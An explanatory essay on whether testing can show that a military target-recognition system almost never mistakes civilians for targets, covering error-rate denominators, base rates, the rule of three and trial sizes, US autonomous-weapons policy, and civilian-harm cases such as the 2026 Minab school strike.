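# Can testing show that a target-recognition system almost never mistakes civilians for targets?

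## How target-recognition systems work and how they are tested

A target-recognition system, or recogniser, is software that uses data from a sensor, such as a camera, thermal imager or radar, to determine whether an object or person is a target of a given kind. Some recognisers only point a human operator to likely targets, while others are part of weapons that can select a target and fire without further human input. In both cases, the error that endangers civilians is misidentification, in which the recogniser labels a civilian or civilian object as a target. Testing is the usual way to measure how often this happens.

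Suppose a developer tests a target-recognition system on 5,000 images of civilian vehicles, and it labels none of them a target. A commander wants to use the system on a road with mixed traffic, under a rule that it may misidentify no more than one civilian vehicle in ten thousand. (That figure is a working assumption, not a legal limit.) Does the test show that the system meets this rule?

A test of 5,000 images without an error does not by itself show that a system almost never mistakes civilians for targets. The test is too small. Even under ideal conditions, it only rules out error rates above about six in ten thousand at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. Conditions are rarely ideal, since the images may show the same forty vehicles repeatedly or come from a single sunny week. How strong this evidence is depends on how the recogniser reaches its decisions and on what the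 test images contain.

### From image to decision

Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the typical recogniser as having two stages. A prescreener scans the whole frame for anything that stands out, such as a hot patch on cold ground, and passes on a list of candidates. A classifier then examines each candidate, rejects clutter (non-targets with target-like features) and can give the rest a category such as "tank" or "truck". Dudgeon's *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (1998), a Lincoln Laboratory report on automatic target recognition in radar images, divides the work in nearly the same way. Detection establishes that some target's signature is present in the data. Classification then distinguishes that signature from those of other targets and, in practice, from those of everything else. Many newer recognisers do both jobs in one neural network,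 but they also produce candidates with scores.

A civilian car that the prescreener passes over cannot be misidentified, because it never reaches the classifier. Testing the classifier alone on cropped pictures of cars will therefore probably give a different error rate from testing the whole recogniser on full frames. The prescreener also affects how many non-targets the classifier has to reject. Schachter compares two prescreeners, one of which must list 8 candidates to catch 95% of the targets while the other must list 64. The longer list contains far more non-targets, any of which the classifier could mistake for a target.

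The classifier gives each candidate a score, say between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles a target. The recogniser declares a target whenever the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Targets tend to score higher than civilian objects, but the two ranges overlap. An army truck half hidden behind a wall may score 0.75, and so may a civilian flatbed carrying pipes. The recogniser ignores both if the threshold is 0.9 and flags both if it is 0.7. The designers would need a better classifier or a better sensor to separate the two vehicles, because no threshold can separate objects with the same score.

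Here is the trade in numbers. The figures are invented: 1,000 images of military trucks, together with the commander's 5,000 images of civilian vehicles.

| What the image really shows | Labelled target, threshold 0.9 | Labelled non-target, threshold 0.9 | Labelled target, threshold 0.7 | Labelled non-target, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck (1,000) | 900 | 100 | 970 | 30 |
| Civilian vehicle (5,000) | 0 | 5,000 | 15 | 4,985 |

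Each half of the table is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each reported one. Lowering the threshold raises the share of trucks found from 90% to 97%, but it also raises the misidentification rate in the test from zero to 15 in 5,000, or 30 in 10,000. The result of zero misidentifications therefore applies only to the original threshold. If a unit in the field lowers the threshold because it thinks it is missing too many enemy trucks, the commander can no longer rely on that result.

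Many published confusion matrices have no row for civilians. Schachter's first example has three rows, for tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers, so the testers showed the recogniser only targets. A recogniser could score 99% on such a test and still classify every tractor as a tank.

Testers often move the threshold through its whole range and plot the share of targets found against the share of non-targets flagged. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and testers commonly compare two recognisers by the area under it. The area is a poor guide to performance at very low false-alarm rates. When two curves cross once, one recogniser does better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones. The recogniser that does worse at a rate of one in ten thousand may still have the larger area, because rates that low occupy only a narrow strip of the plot.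 Schachter argues that a recogniser meant for extremely few false alarms needs different algorithms for best performance, not merely a higher threshold.

A score threshold of 0.9999 does not guarantee the required rate, because the score is not necessarily a probability. A score of 0.8 for "tank" is a probability estimate only under certain assumptions, often that all target types are equally common and that the training data resemble the data at hand. Schachter also says that the measured rates describe performance in a controlled experiment and predict future performance only to the extent that future data have similar characteristics.

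### What goes into a trial

A trial is one test case, with a known right answer, shown to the recogniser. The answer comes from the ground truth, a record the testers keep while they collect the data. It lists each vehicle's type and location, the weather, and the sensor's position and angle. A satellite-positioning transponder on a vehicle gives its location but doesn't show which pixels in the image belong to it. A human analyst usually marks those, so Schachter calls the result expert opinion rather than absolute truth. This is a serious problem when the permitted error rate may be lower than the analyst's own.

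Operating conditions are all the factors that might affect how well the recogniser performs. They include the state of the target, the type and angle of the sensor, the background and the weather, the recogniser's own settings, and interactions among these, such as a vehicle parked against a tree line. Testers sort their data into bins, each with one pattern of conditions. Four distances, six viewing angles, three kinds of weather, day and night, and five types of vehicle make 720 bins, even without counting dust, snow or a cracked lens. If the commander's 5,000 images were spread evenly across those 720 bins, each would hold about seven.

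Dudgeon explains that even the targets vary too much to cover easily. Tanks turn their turrets, crews open hatches and strap on fuel drums, toolboxes and shovels, and trucks drive loaded or empty, with or without a canvas roof. In radar images, changing the beam's angle by a few degrees is enough to alter the grainy pattern across the whole target. Backgrounds vary even more, and they include objects for which the recogniser has no model. Civilians are harder to cover than targets because a developer can list the target types and measure them, but nobody has a list of everything that civilians drive, tow or carry.

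Dudgeon uses "confuser" for any non-target that is easy to mistake for a target. Schachter uses it only for a target-like object that testers deliberately include in an experiment to see whether it fools the recogniser. A test full of confusers is useful for finding where a recogniser fails, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the recogniser will err on an ordinary road, because the testers chose the proportion of difficult objects and it need not match the proportion on the road.

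The scoring rules need as much attention as the images. Suppose an army truck is a target and a farmer drives the same model. Schachter asks whether detecting the civilian version should count as a correct detection or a false alarm, and mentions that testers can resolve such disputes by creating a "don't care" class, whose members don't affect the score. That is a sensible compromise for a contest between suppliers, but it could be disastrous for the commander, because the farmer is among the people most likely to be misidentified and the test would not count those errors. She should ask which objects the testers chose not to score before she looks at the error rate.

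### From stored data to the field

Testing normally begins with stored data. The developer or an independent tester runs the recogniser on recorded images with known answers and fills in the confusion matrix. This is cheap, fast and repeatable, and tests with thousands of trials are done this way. The main danger is that the developer has already seen the test images or very similar ones, or has adjusted the software between repeated runs of the same test. A good score may then show only that the recogniser has learned the test.

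Field trials on a range come next, with real vehicles, real sensors and often real aircraft. They expose the recogniser to things that a stored set of images may lack, such as platform vibration or, in one of Schachter's examples, dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor. They are also expensive, because testers pay for flight hours, the range, foreign military vehicles and their drivers. Schachter recalls tests where dozens of participants went home because one piece of equipment had broken. He also estimates that verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require ground truth for an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which is not feasible.

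In an operational test, troops like those who would use the weapon in war operate it under conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange, ideally against an opponent who tries to deceive it. The results are evidence about the whole system, including its crew and procedures. An operational test usually has far fewer trials than a test on stored data, because each trial requires an exercise rather than a fraction of a second of computing.

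Checks continue after the armed forces put a weapon into use. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls for collecting data from fielded systems, testing again when the software changes, and monitoring for changes in the design or environment that make more testing necessary. It also calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". Because an enemy will change its vehicles and camouflage, developers need to update AI systems quickly, and the directive requires tests to confirm that they can rapidly reprogram these systems on new input data. But a recogniser retrained on new data is statistically a different recogniser, so the old version's error-free trials don't automatically count as evidence for the new one. Faster updates also leave less time to gather new evidence.

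### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires verification and realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a system works as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons outside a few defensive and non-lethal categories before development and again before fielding. In the first review, they check for plans to establish reliability to a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

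The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It contains no error rate, for civilians or for anything else, and no confidence level or number of trials. The Department of Defense assigns one of its under secretaries to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not state any. The glossary comes closest to an answer. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and expressly not as achieving the lowest possible risk. The policy therefore accepts that the rate of unintended engagements will be above zero, but does not specify what rate is acceptable.

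There is a decent case for leaving the number out. A gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles in a town should not have to meet the same limit, and a standard that varies with the consequences allows for that. But a programme manager and a critic can then read the same test report, disagree about whether the confidence is sufficient, and find nothing in the directive to settle the matter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair with respect to detailed procedures, though the directive does require developmental and operational tests of whether the AI is robust "according to design requirements". A programme could write one in ten thousand into those requirements, but the directive does not oblige it to.

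The policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask, among other things, what would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing and evaluation. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December no public report of a new text had appeared. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning one. In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee put testing provisions into its draft of the annual defence policy bill in June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous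 Weapons Rules* that the draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office, which that year's Pentagon budget request cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that these systems work as anticipated. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is sparer and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate text largely tracks the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Coons and Reed (2026). That bill's testing provisions repeat much of the directive's language and, like the directive, contain no error rate. In the summer Liang judged the draft's path through Congress uncertain.

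The commander thus has a test that is too small and a policy that doesn't tell her how large it should have been. The case for thinking that testing alone will seldom answer her question runs as follows:

1. A recogniser for use among civilians must have a very low misidentification rate, for which one in ten thousand serves as the working figure.
2. Showing such a rate by testing, at 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 trials without an error, and more if any errors occur.
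3. Those trials carry their full weight only if they are independent of one another, correctly labelled and representative of the intended use.
4. Trials that meet all these conditions are rarely available in such numbers.
5. Simulation, prior evidence and records from the field can fill only part of the gap.
6. Testing can therefore seldom show that a recogniser meets the limit, though it can support weaker claims about stated conditions.

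## What a misidentification rate counts

The commander's rule allows the system to misidentify at most one in ten thousand civilian vehicles as a target. A supplier may tell her that the system raises one false alarm every hundred hours, or that it is 99% accurate. She can't tell from either figure whether the system meets her rule, because neither is a rate per civilian vehicle.

### The numerator and the denominator

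The misidentification rate is the number of civilians and civilian objects that a recogniser labels as targets, divided by the number it examines. It doesn't depend on how many real targets are present. Schachter's *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a more general quantity, the probability of false alarm, as the number of false alarms divided by the number of opportunities for one. He concedes that the number of opportunities is an imprecise concept. Testers often divide the images into tiles the size of an average target and count each tile as an opportunity, even if it contains only sky. Correctly rejecting these empty tiles gives a recogniser a very low false-alarm rate, even if it often mistakes civilian cars for targets.

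Counting vehicles rather than tiles avoids this, but testers still have to decide which vehicles to count as examined. Suppose 10,000 civilian vehicles drive through the sensor's view. The prescreener passes 2,000 of them to the classifier, which labels one a target. The misidentification rate is one in 10,000 if testers count every vehicle in view, or one in 2,000 if they count only those the classifier received. The commander cares about all the vehicles on the road, so her rule refers to the first figure. A vehicle counts once each time it drives through the view, no matter how many frames it appears in.

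The rate is also an average over everyone examined. Suppose the recogniser never mistakes an ordinary car but misidentifies one in a hundred flatbeds carrying pipes, and such flatbeds make up 1% of the traffic. The overall rate is one in ten thousand, which is the commander's limit, but the flatbed drivers bear all the risk.

### Errors per hour, square kilometre and frame

Schachter lists false alarm rates per megapixel, per frame, per square kilometre, per unit of time and per square degree of the sensor's field of view. All of them count every false alarm equally, so mistaking a hot rock for a target raises the rate as much as mistaking a family car for one. They also depend on how many civilians are nearby.

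A recogniser that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in ten thousand, and makes no other errors, will average one misidentification every 25 hours over a road that carries 400 civilian vehicles an hour. Over a desert track with two civilian vehicles an hour, it will average one every 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous watching. A supplier who tested only over the desert could truthfully advertise the 5,000-hour figure, but it would badly mislead a buyer who planned to watch the busy road.

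Rates per square kilometre have the same problem. Suppose a system raises one false alarm per thousand square kilometres, and every false alarm is a civilian vehicle. If there are 20 such vehicles per square kilometre, the system misidentifies one in 20,000 of them. It misidentifies one in 100 in empty country with one vehicle per ten square kilometres.

With video, the result depends on how the testers count. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. If the recogniser labels one bus a target for the ten seconds it is in view, testers can record 300 false alarms, which is one per 360 frames, or a single false alarm in 108,000 frames. Schachter raises this problem with a rock that sets off 30 false alarms a second, and leaves each project to choose its own rule. (Counting frames of one video as separate trials also inflates the apparent size of a test.)

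### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all answers, on targets and civilians alike, that are right. It can rise while civilians become less safe, so a buyer who chooses the more accurate setting may choose the one that is more dangerous to civilians. In the invented test of trucks and civilian vehicles, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 98.3% to 99.3%, because the recogniser finds 70 more trucks and misidentifies only 15 civilian vehicles.

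When targets are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system tells targets from civilians. If there are 100 targets among 100,000 civilian vehicles, software that labels every vehicle civilian is 99.9% accurate.

### How many nominated targets are civilian

A recogniser can meet the commander's limit and still nominate (label as targets) more civilian vehicles than real targets. Suppose 100 enemy trucks and 100,000 civilian vehicles pass through a district, and the recogniser detects 90% of the trucks and misidentifies one civilian vehicle in ten thousand. On average, it will nominate 90 trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, so one nomination in ten will be a civilian vehicle. If only 10 of the trucks had passed through, it would have nominated an average of 9 trucks and 10 civilian vehicles.

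The two figures answer different questions. The misidentification rate starts from a civilian vehicle and gives the chance that the recogniser nominates it. The civilian share starts from a nomination and gives the chance that it is a civilian. If *r* is the misidentification rate, *C* the number of civilian vehicles examined, *d* the share of targets detected and *T* the number of targets, the civilian share of nominations is

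*rC* / (*rC* + *dT*).

With *r*, *d* and *T* fixed, the share depends entirely on how many civilians there are:

| Civilian vehicles examined | Trucks nominated | Civilian vehicles nominated (average) | Civilian share of nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 100 | 53% |

When there are 9,000 civilian vehicles for every truck, the system nominates equal numbers of each. Above that ratio, a nomination is more likely to be a civilian vehicle than a target. With a million civilian vehicles and 100 trucks, keeping civilian vehicles below 1% of nominations would require a misidentification rate below about one in 1.1 million.

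This is easy to miss in a test. Schachter uses "report reliability" for the proportion of reported detections that are real targets, and testers can compute it from any confusion matrix. In the invented test, the recogniser nominates 970 trucks and 15 civilian vehicles at the 0.7 threshold, so only 1.5% of its nominations are civilian. But that test had five civilian vehicles for every truck. On a road with 10,000 civilian vehicles for every truck, the same recogniser at the same threshold would nominate about 30 civilian vehicles for each truck it found, and 97% of its nominations would be civilian.

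An engagement is one use of force against one target, and not every nomination leads to one. If a crew reviews the 100 nominations from the district, approves all 90 trucks and rejects eight of the ten civilian vehicles, it will carry out 92 engagements, two of them against civilians. The rate is then one in 46 per engagement, compared with one in ten per nomination and one in ten thousand per civilian vehicle, for the same software in the same district. A weapon that fires without review engages every target it nominates, except those it lacks the time or ammunition to engage.

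### How many errors to expect

The first premise of the argument is that a recogniser for use among civilians must have a very low misidentification rate. The case for it is mostly multiplication. The expected number of misidentifications is the rate times the number of civilians examined, and a recogniser can examine a great many. In these invented cases, each drone examines 500 civilian vehicles a day:

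| Use | Civilian vehicles examined | Errors at 1 in 1,000 | Errors at 1 in 10,000 | Errors at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short patrol | 200 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| One drone for 38 days | 19,000 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| A hundred drones for 38 days | 1,900,000 | 1,900 | 190 | 19 |

At a misidentification rate of one in a thousand, which looks respectable for image recognition, a single drone makes about one misidentification every two days. At one in ten thousand, it makes about two in the whole period, but the fleet makes five a day, which still looks like too many.

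Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of that year's war. Estimating the errors among that many engagements requires a rate per engagement, but the commander's rate of one in ten thousand is per civilian vehicle examined. The number of strikes doesn't show how many civilian objects people or software examined before choosing targets. Multiplying 13,000 by the commander's rate anyway would give 1.3 expected errors and, if errors were independent, about a 73% chance of at least one. If the rate per engagement were one in 46, as in the reviewed district, 13,000 engagements would include about 280 against misidentified civilians. Both error rates are invented, so neither result is an estimate for Iran, but they show how far apart the results for the same software can be when the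 wrong denominator is used.

CNA, a US research organisation that analyses military operations, gives underwater warfare and air defence as settings where forces rarely meet civilians or can easily identify them (CNA 2018). A recogniser that examines 20 civilian craft a year and misidentifies one in a thousand will make an error about once in fifty years. That may be tolerable if the craft are small boats but not if they are airliners, because the rate counts each misidentified craft once, however many people are aboard. The acceptable error rate therefore has to depend on where and how much the weapon is used, and against what. A limit of one in ten thousand is not too strict for a recogniser that watches busy roads for weeks.

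### Comparison with human soldiers

Advocates of these weapons can object that no absolute limit is fair, because soldiers also mistake civilians for targets. If soldiers misidentify one civilian in a thousand and a recogniser would misidentify one in five thousand under the same conditions, a limit of one in ten thousand keeps the safer option out of use and gets people killed. This is a good objection, and CNA accepts its main premise, saying that the moral question about autonomous weapons depends partly on how their risk to civilians compares with the risk from human combatants.

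Human error is common enough to matter. In an analysis of actual operations, CNA found that misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. CNA gives three examples. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers at an observation post attacked a group of girls who were cutting grass with sickles, killing one and wounding four. The soldiers had seen them moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which insurgents had attacked the soldiers before, and one girl seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. Elsewhere, snipers killed a farmer who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. In Uruzgan province in 2010, imagery analysts told a drone crew that there were children in a convoy, but the troops deciding whether to attack never heard this, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

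But "about half" is a share of casualties, not a rate per decision. It would be the same if soldiers misidentified one civilian in a hundred or one in a million, as long as other causes of civilian harm changed in proportion. CNA gives neither the number of incidents behind the figure nor the number of civilians whom soldiers examined and correctly left alone. The finding shows that people make mistakes, but the commander cannot use it to set a limit for software.

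That second number would be very hard to obtain. A soldier at a checkpoint may judge hundreds of people a day to be civilians and record none of those decisions, whereas software can log every object it scores. The number of errors is also uncertain, because many errors in war are never discovered. Researchers could score soldiers and a recogniser on the same images, but the result might not carry over to combat. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers in Kunar every day of the previous week, and the soldiers expected another attack that day. People looking at pictures in a quiet room don't expect to be attacked. The Uruzgan error came partly from a message that a crew failed to pass on, and a test of individual eyesight would not detect that kind of failure.

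Published comparisons tend to report accuracy rather than misidentification rates. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's main AI targeting programme. Maven was about 60% accurate, against 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad conditions. The systems have changed since then, but even when the figures were new, they could not have shown whether Maven or the analysts mistook civilians for targets more often. For example, a recogniser that misses four tanks in ten is 60% accurate on tanks, even if it never mistakes a civilian car for one.

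Comparing engagements is more practical, because armed forces do record those. CNA recommends that states compare rates of inadvertent engagements, meaning mistaken attacks on civilians or friendly forces, between autonomous and other weapons. It also reports a study of Afghanistan in which drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their sharper imagery and smaller weapons. CNA attributes the difference to how forces used drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and says the result applies only to that period and setting. Such comparisons are easy to misread, because if commanders send one kind of weapon to villages and the other to open desert, the first may have the worse record even if it identifies people better.

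Showing that a recogniser misidentifies a smaller share of civilians than soldiers do would not settle the matter either, because automation changes how much force an army can use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, thinks autonomous weapons may prove safer in the aggregate but warns that they raise the possible volume of strikes. A recogniser that misidentifies civilians at a fifth of the rate soldiers do, but examines ten times as many, will misidentify twice as many. The comparison with soldiers is a reason to treat one in ten thousand as negotiable, but it can't provide a replacement figure until someone measures the human rate with a proper denominator.

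### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In ordinary terms, somebody mistook a school for a military target, but whether a misidentification rate would include the mistake depends on who or what made it.

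The preliminary US investigation traced the mistake to an old record. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on data labelling the building as military, and that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used this data to set the missile's coordinates. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

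Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Later reports described a larger role for software. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The warnings were built into the platform that officers used to develop targets. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that the Maven Smart System, which by then combined many kinds of intelligence, had recommended the site for attack, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so the account may change. On current evidence, Maven probably contributed to a strike based on a false record, but none of these reports attributes the error to software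 misidentifying an image of a school as a military building.

Suppose the missile had carried a flawless recogniser to confirm that the building below matched the one in its target file. The recogniser would have found a match, and a tester who took the file as ground truth would have scored it as correct. The misidentification rate would not have included the worst known targeting error of the war. Better image analysis might have prevented the strike if someone had used it to check the file. Albergotti reports that reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images, though it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The rate doesn't count a failure to request that comparison either.

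A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If Maven reported only a vehicle, its detection was correct, and the fatal judgement that the vehicle was hostile came afterwards.

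Other deaths have nothing to do with recognition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an explosion at an Iranian wedding that killed at least two women and two children, according to an Iranian health official. It apparently came from a US missile that missed its target, though personnel had checked the target's location several times beforehand. CNA attributed about half of the civilian casualties it analyzed in Afghanistan to misidentification, so even perfect identification would not have prevented the other half.

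## How many trials a low error rate requires

Showing with 95% confidence that the misidentification rate is at most one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 trials without an error. That figure is a best case because it assumes the trials are independent, correctly labelled and representative.

### The rule of three

If a recogniser has a misidentification rate of *p*, it gets one civilian vehicle right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of getting 5,000 in a row right is 0.7% at a rate of one in a thousand, 22% at three in ten thousand, and 61% at one in ten thousand. A test of 5,000 images with no errors is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, but weak evidence against three in ten thousand, which is three times the commander's limit.

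Statisticians need a line between the rates that a clean test makes implausible and the rates that it leaves open. The usual convention puts the line at the rate for which a clean test has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without an error. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the rule's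 bound is slightly too high. For a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials, the rule gives a bound of 15%, while *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact figure as about 14%. Researchers who study automated vehicles use the same arithmetic with miles in place of trials.

For the commander's 5,000 images, the rule gives 3/5,000, or one in 1,667, and the exact calculation gives one in 1,670. Her error-free test therefore supports a claim of about one error in 1,700 images, but she needs a rate six times lower.

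### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the method, not this particular recogniser. If testers compute bounds this way for many recognisers, the bound will fall below the true error rate in at most 5% of the tests.

It doesn't follow that a recogniser with a clean test of the right size has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a recogniser whose true rate is just above one in ten thousand, and each recogniser takes a test of 29,956 trials. About five will pass by luck, and all five will be over the limit. If all 100 had been far below the limit, most would have passed, and every pass would have been correct. The share of bad recognisers among those that pass depends on what the suppliers submit, which the test doesn't measure. (Bayesian methods bring in evidence of that kind, and can sometimes save trials by doing so.)

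The upper bound is also not an estimate of the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when they enter later calculations. Suppose recogniser A makes no errors in 5,000 trials, and recogniser B makes 20 in 50,000. Both upper bounds are about six in ten thousand, but B's is slightly lower, so a buyer who ranks them by upper bound will choose B. Yet B's errors show that its error rate almost certainly exceeds the commander's limit, while A may well meet it.

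### Trials needed for lower rates

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of clean trials that a given rate requires:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Misidentification rate to show | Clean trials, 90% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
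| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while showing that the error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. If the commander wants the limit to hold separately by day and by night, she needs 29,956 error-free trials for each.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A widely used set of 520 prompts is large enough to test for a harm that occurs once in a hundred answers, which takes 299 clean trials, but far too small to test for rare harms. Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift belief between two candidate error rates. For the 5,000 images, her formula shows that a clean result is 90 times as likely from a recogniser at the commander's limit as from one at ten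 times the limit. But it is only 1.3 times as likely from a recogniser at half the limit as from one at the limit, so it hardly distinguishes those two.

### What errors cost

A recogniser can make an error in a test and still meet the limit, but showing this takes more trials. The usual method is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. It is the rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would have a 5% chance. With no errors, it reduces to the equation behind the rule of three. With one error, testers must add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

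(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

Showing that the error rate is below one in ten thousand takes about 47,400 trials if the system makes one error, and about 63,000 if it makes two. A single error in the commander's test of 5,000 images would have raised her upper bound on the error rate from six in ten thousand to about nine and a half in ten thousand.

Testers must decide how many errors to allow before they start. Suppose a developer plans an error-free test of 29,956 trials but sees one error, so he extends the test to 47,400 trials. After a second error, he extends it to 63,000. Although he uses the correct bound for the number of errors at each stage, a recogniser with an error rate exactly at the limit now has three chances to pass. It will pass 9% of the time instead of 5%, and would eventually pass if he could keep extending the test without limit.

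### The risk of failing a good recogniser

The error-free test protects the commander from accepting a bad recogniser, but it gives a developer little protection against having a good one rejected. Suppose the true error rate is one in 20,000, half the limit. The recogniser will make an average of 1.5 errors in 29,956 trials, and its chance of making none is only 22%. The test will therefore reject it nearly four times out of five.

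Statisticians call the chance of passing a system that deserves to pass the power of the test. Allowing some errors raises the power, but the test must grow to keep the same protection against bad recognisers. All the tests below show a rate of one in ten thousand at 95% confidence:

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
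|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% | Over 99% |

A developer whose recogniser has half the maximum allowed error rate therefore needs about 194,000 trials, with up to 12 errors allowed, to have at least an 80% chance of passing. The alternative is to build a much better recogniser. One with an error rate of 1 in 134,000 has an 80% chance of passing the error-free test.

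Developers in other fields do the latter. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the tests that fingerprint and face scanners must pass to be certified by this industry body. At the strictest level, a scanner may accept a stranger as its owner in at most one in ten thousand transactions. The document notes that vendors aim for error rates well below the requirement, so that chance variation in a test doesn't lead to them being denied certification.

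The same problem affects small military tests with modest goals. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives the example of a system that must show 81% reliability at 80% confidence in 50 trials. The system must actually be 88.5% reliable to have a 79% chance of passing. The report concludes that testers need "either large samples or modest goals in inference or both".

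A harsh test's tendency to fail good recognisers matters to the commander, even though it errs on the side of protecting civilians. If good recognisers fail most of the time, developers and programme managers will want to try again, and repeated attempts weaken the protection the test was meant to give.

### Stopping early

Testers can save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear. In a test that allows no errors, they can stop at the first error because the recogniser has already failed. A poor recogniser that misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand will usually fail within the first few thousand trials.

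Abraham Wald developed a more general sequential test in the 1940s. After each trial, testers compare how probable the results so far would be for a good recogniser, say one with an error rate of half the limit, and for a bad one with an error rate at the limit. They pass the recogniser if the results are sufficiently more probable for the good one, fail it if they are sufficiently more probable for the bad one, and otherwise continue testing. With roughly the same risks as the test of 194,400 trials, Wald's approximate formulas give an average of 124,000 trials for a recogniser at half the limit and 69,000 for one at the limit. The true averages are somewhat higher, but the saving is still large.

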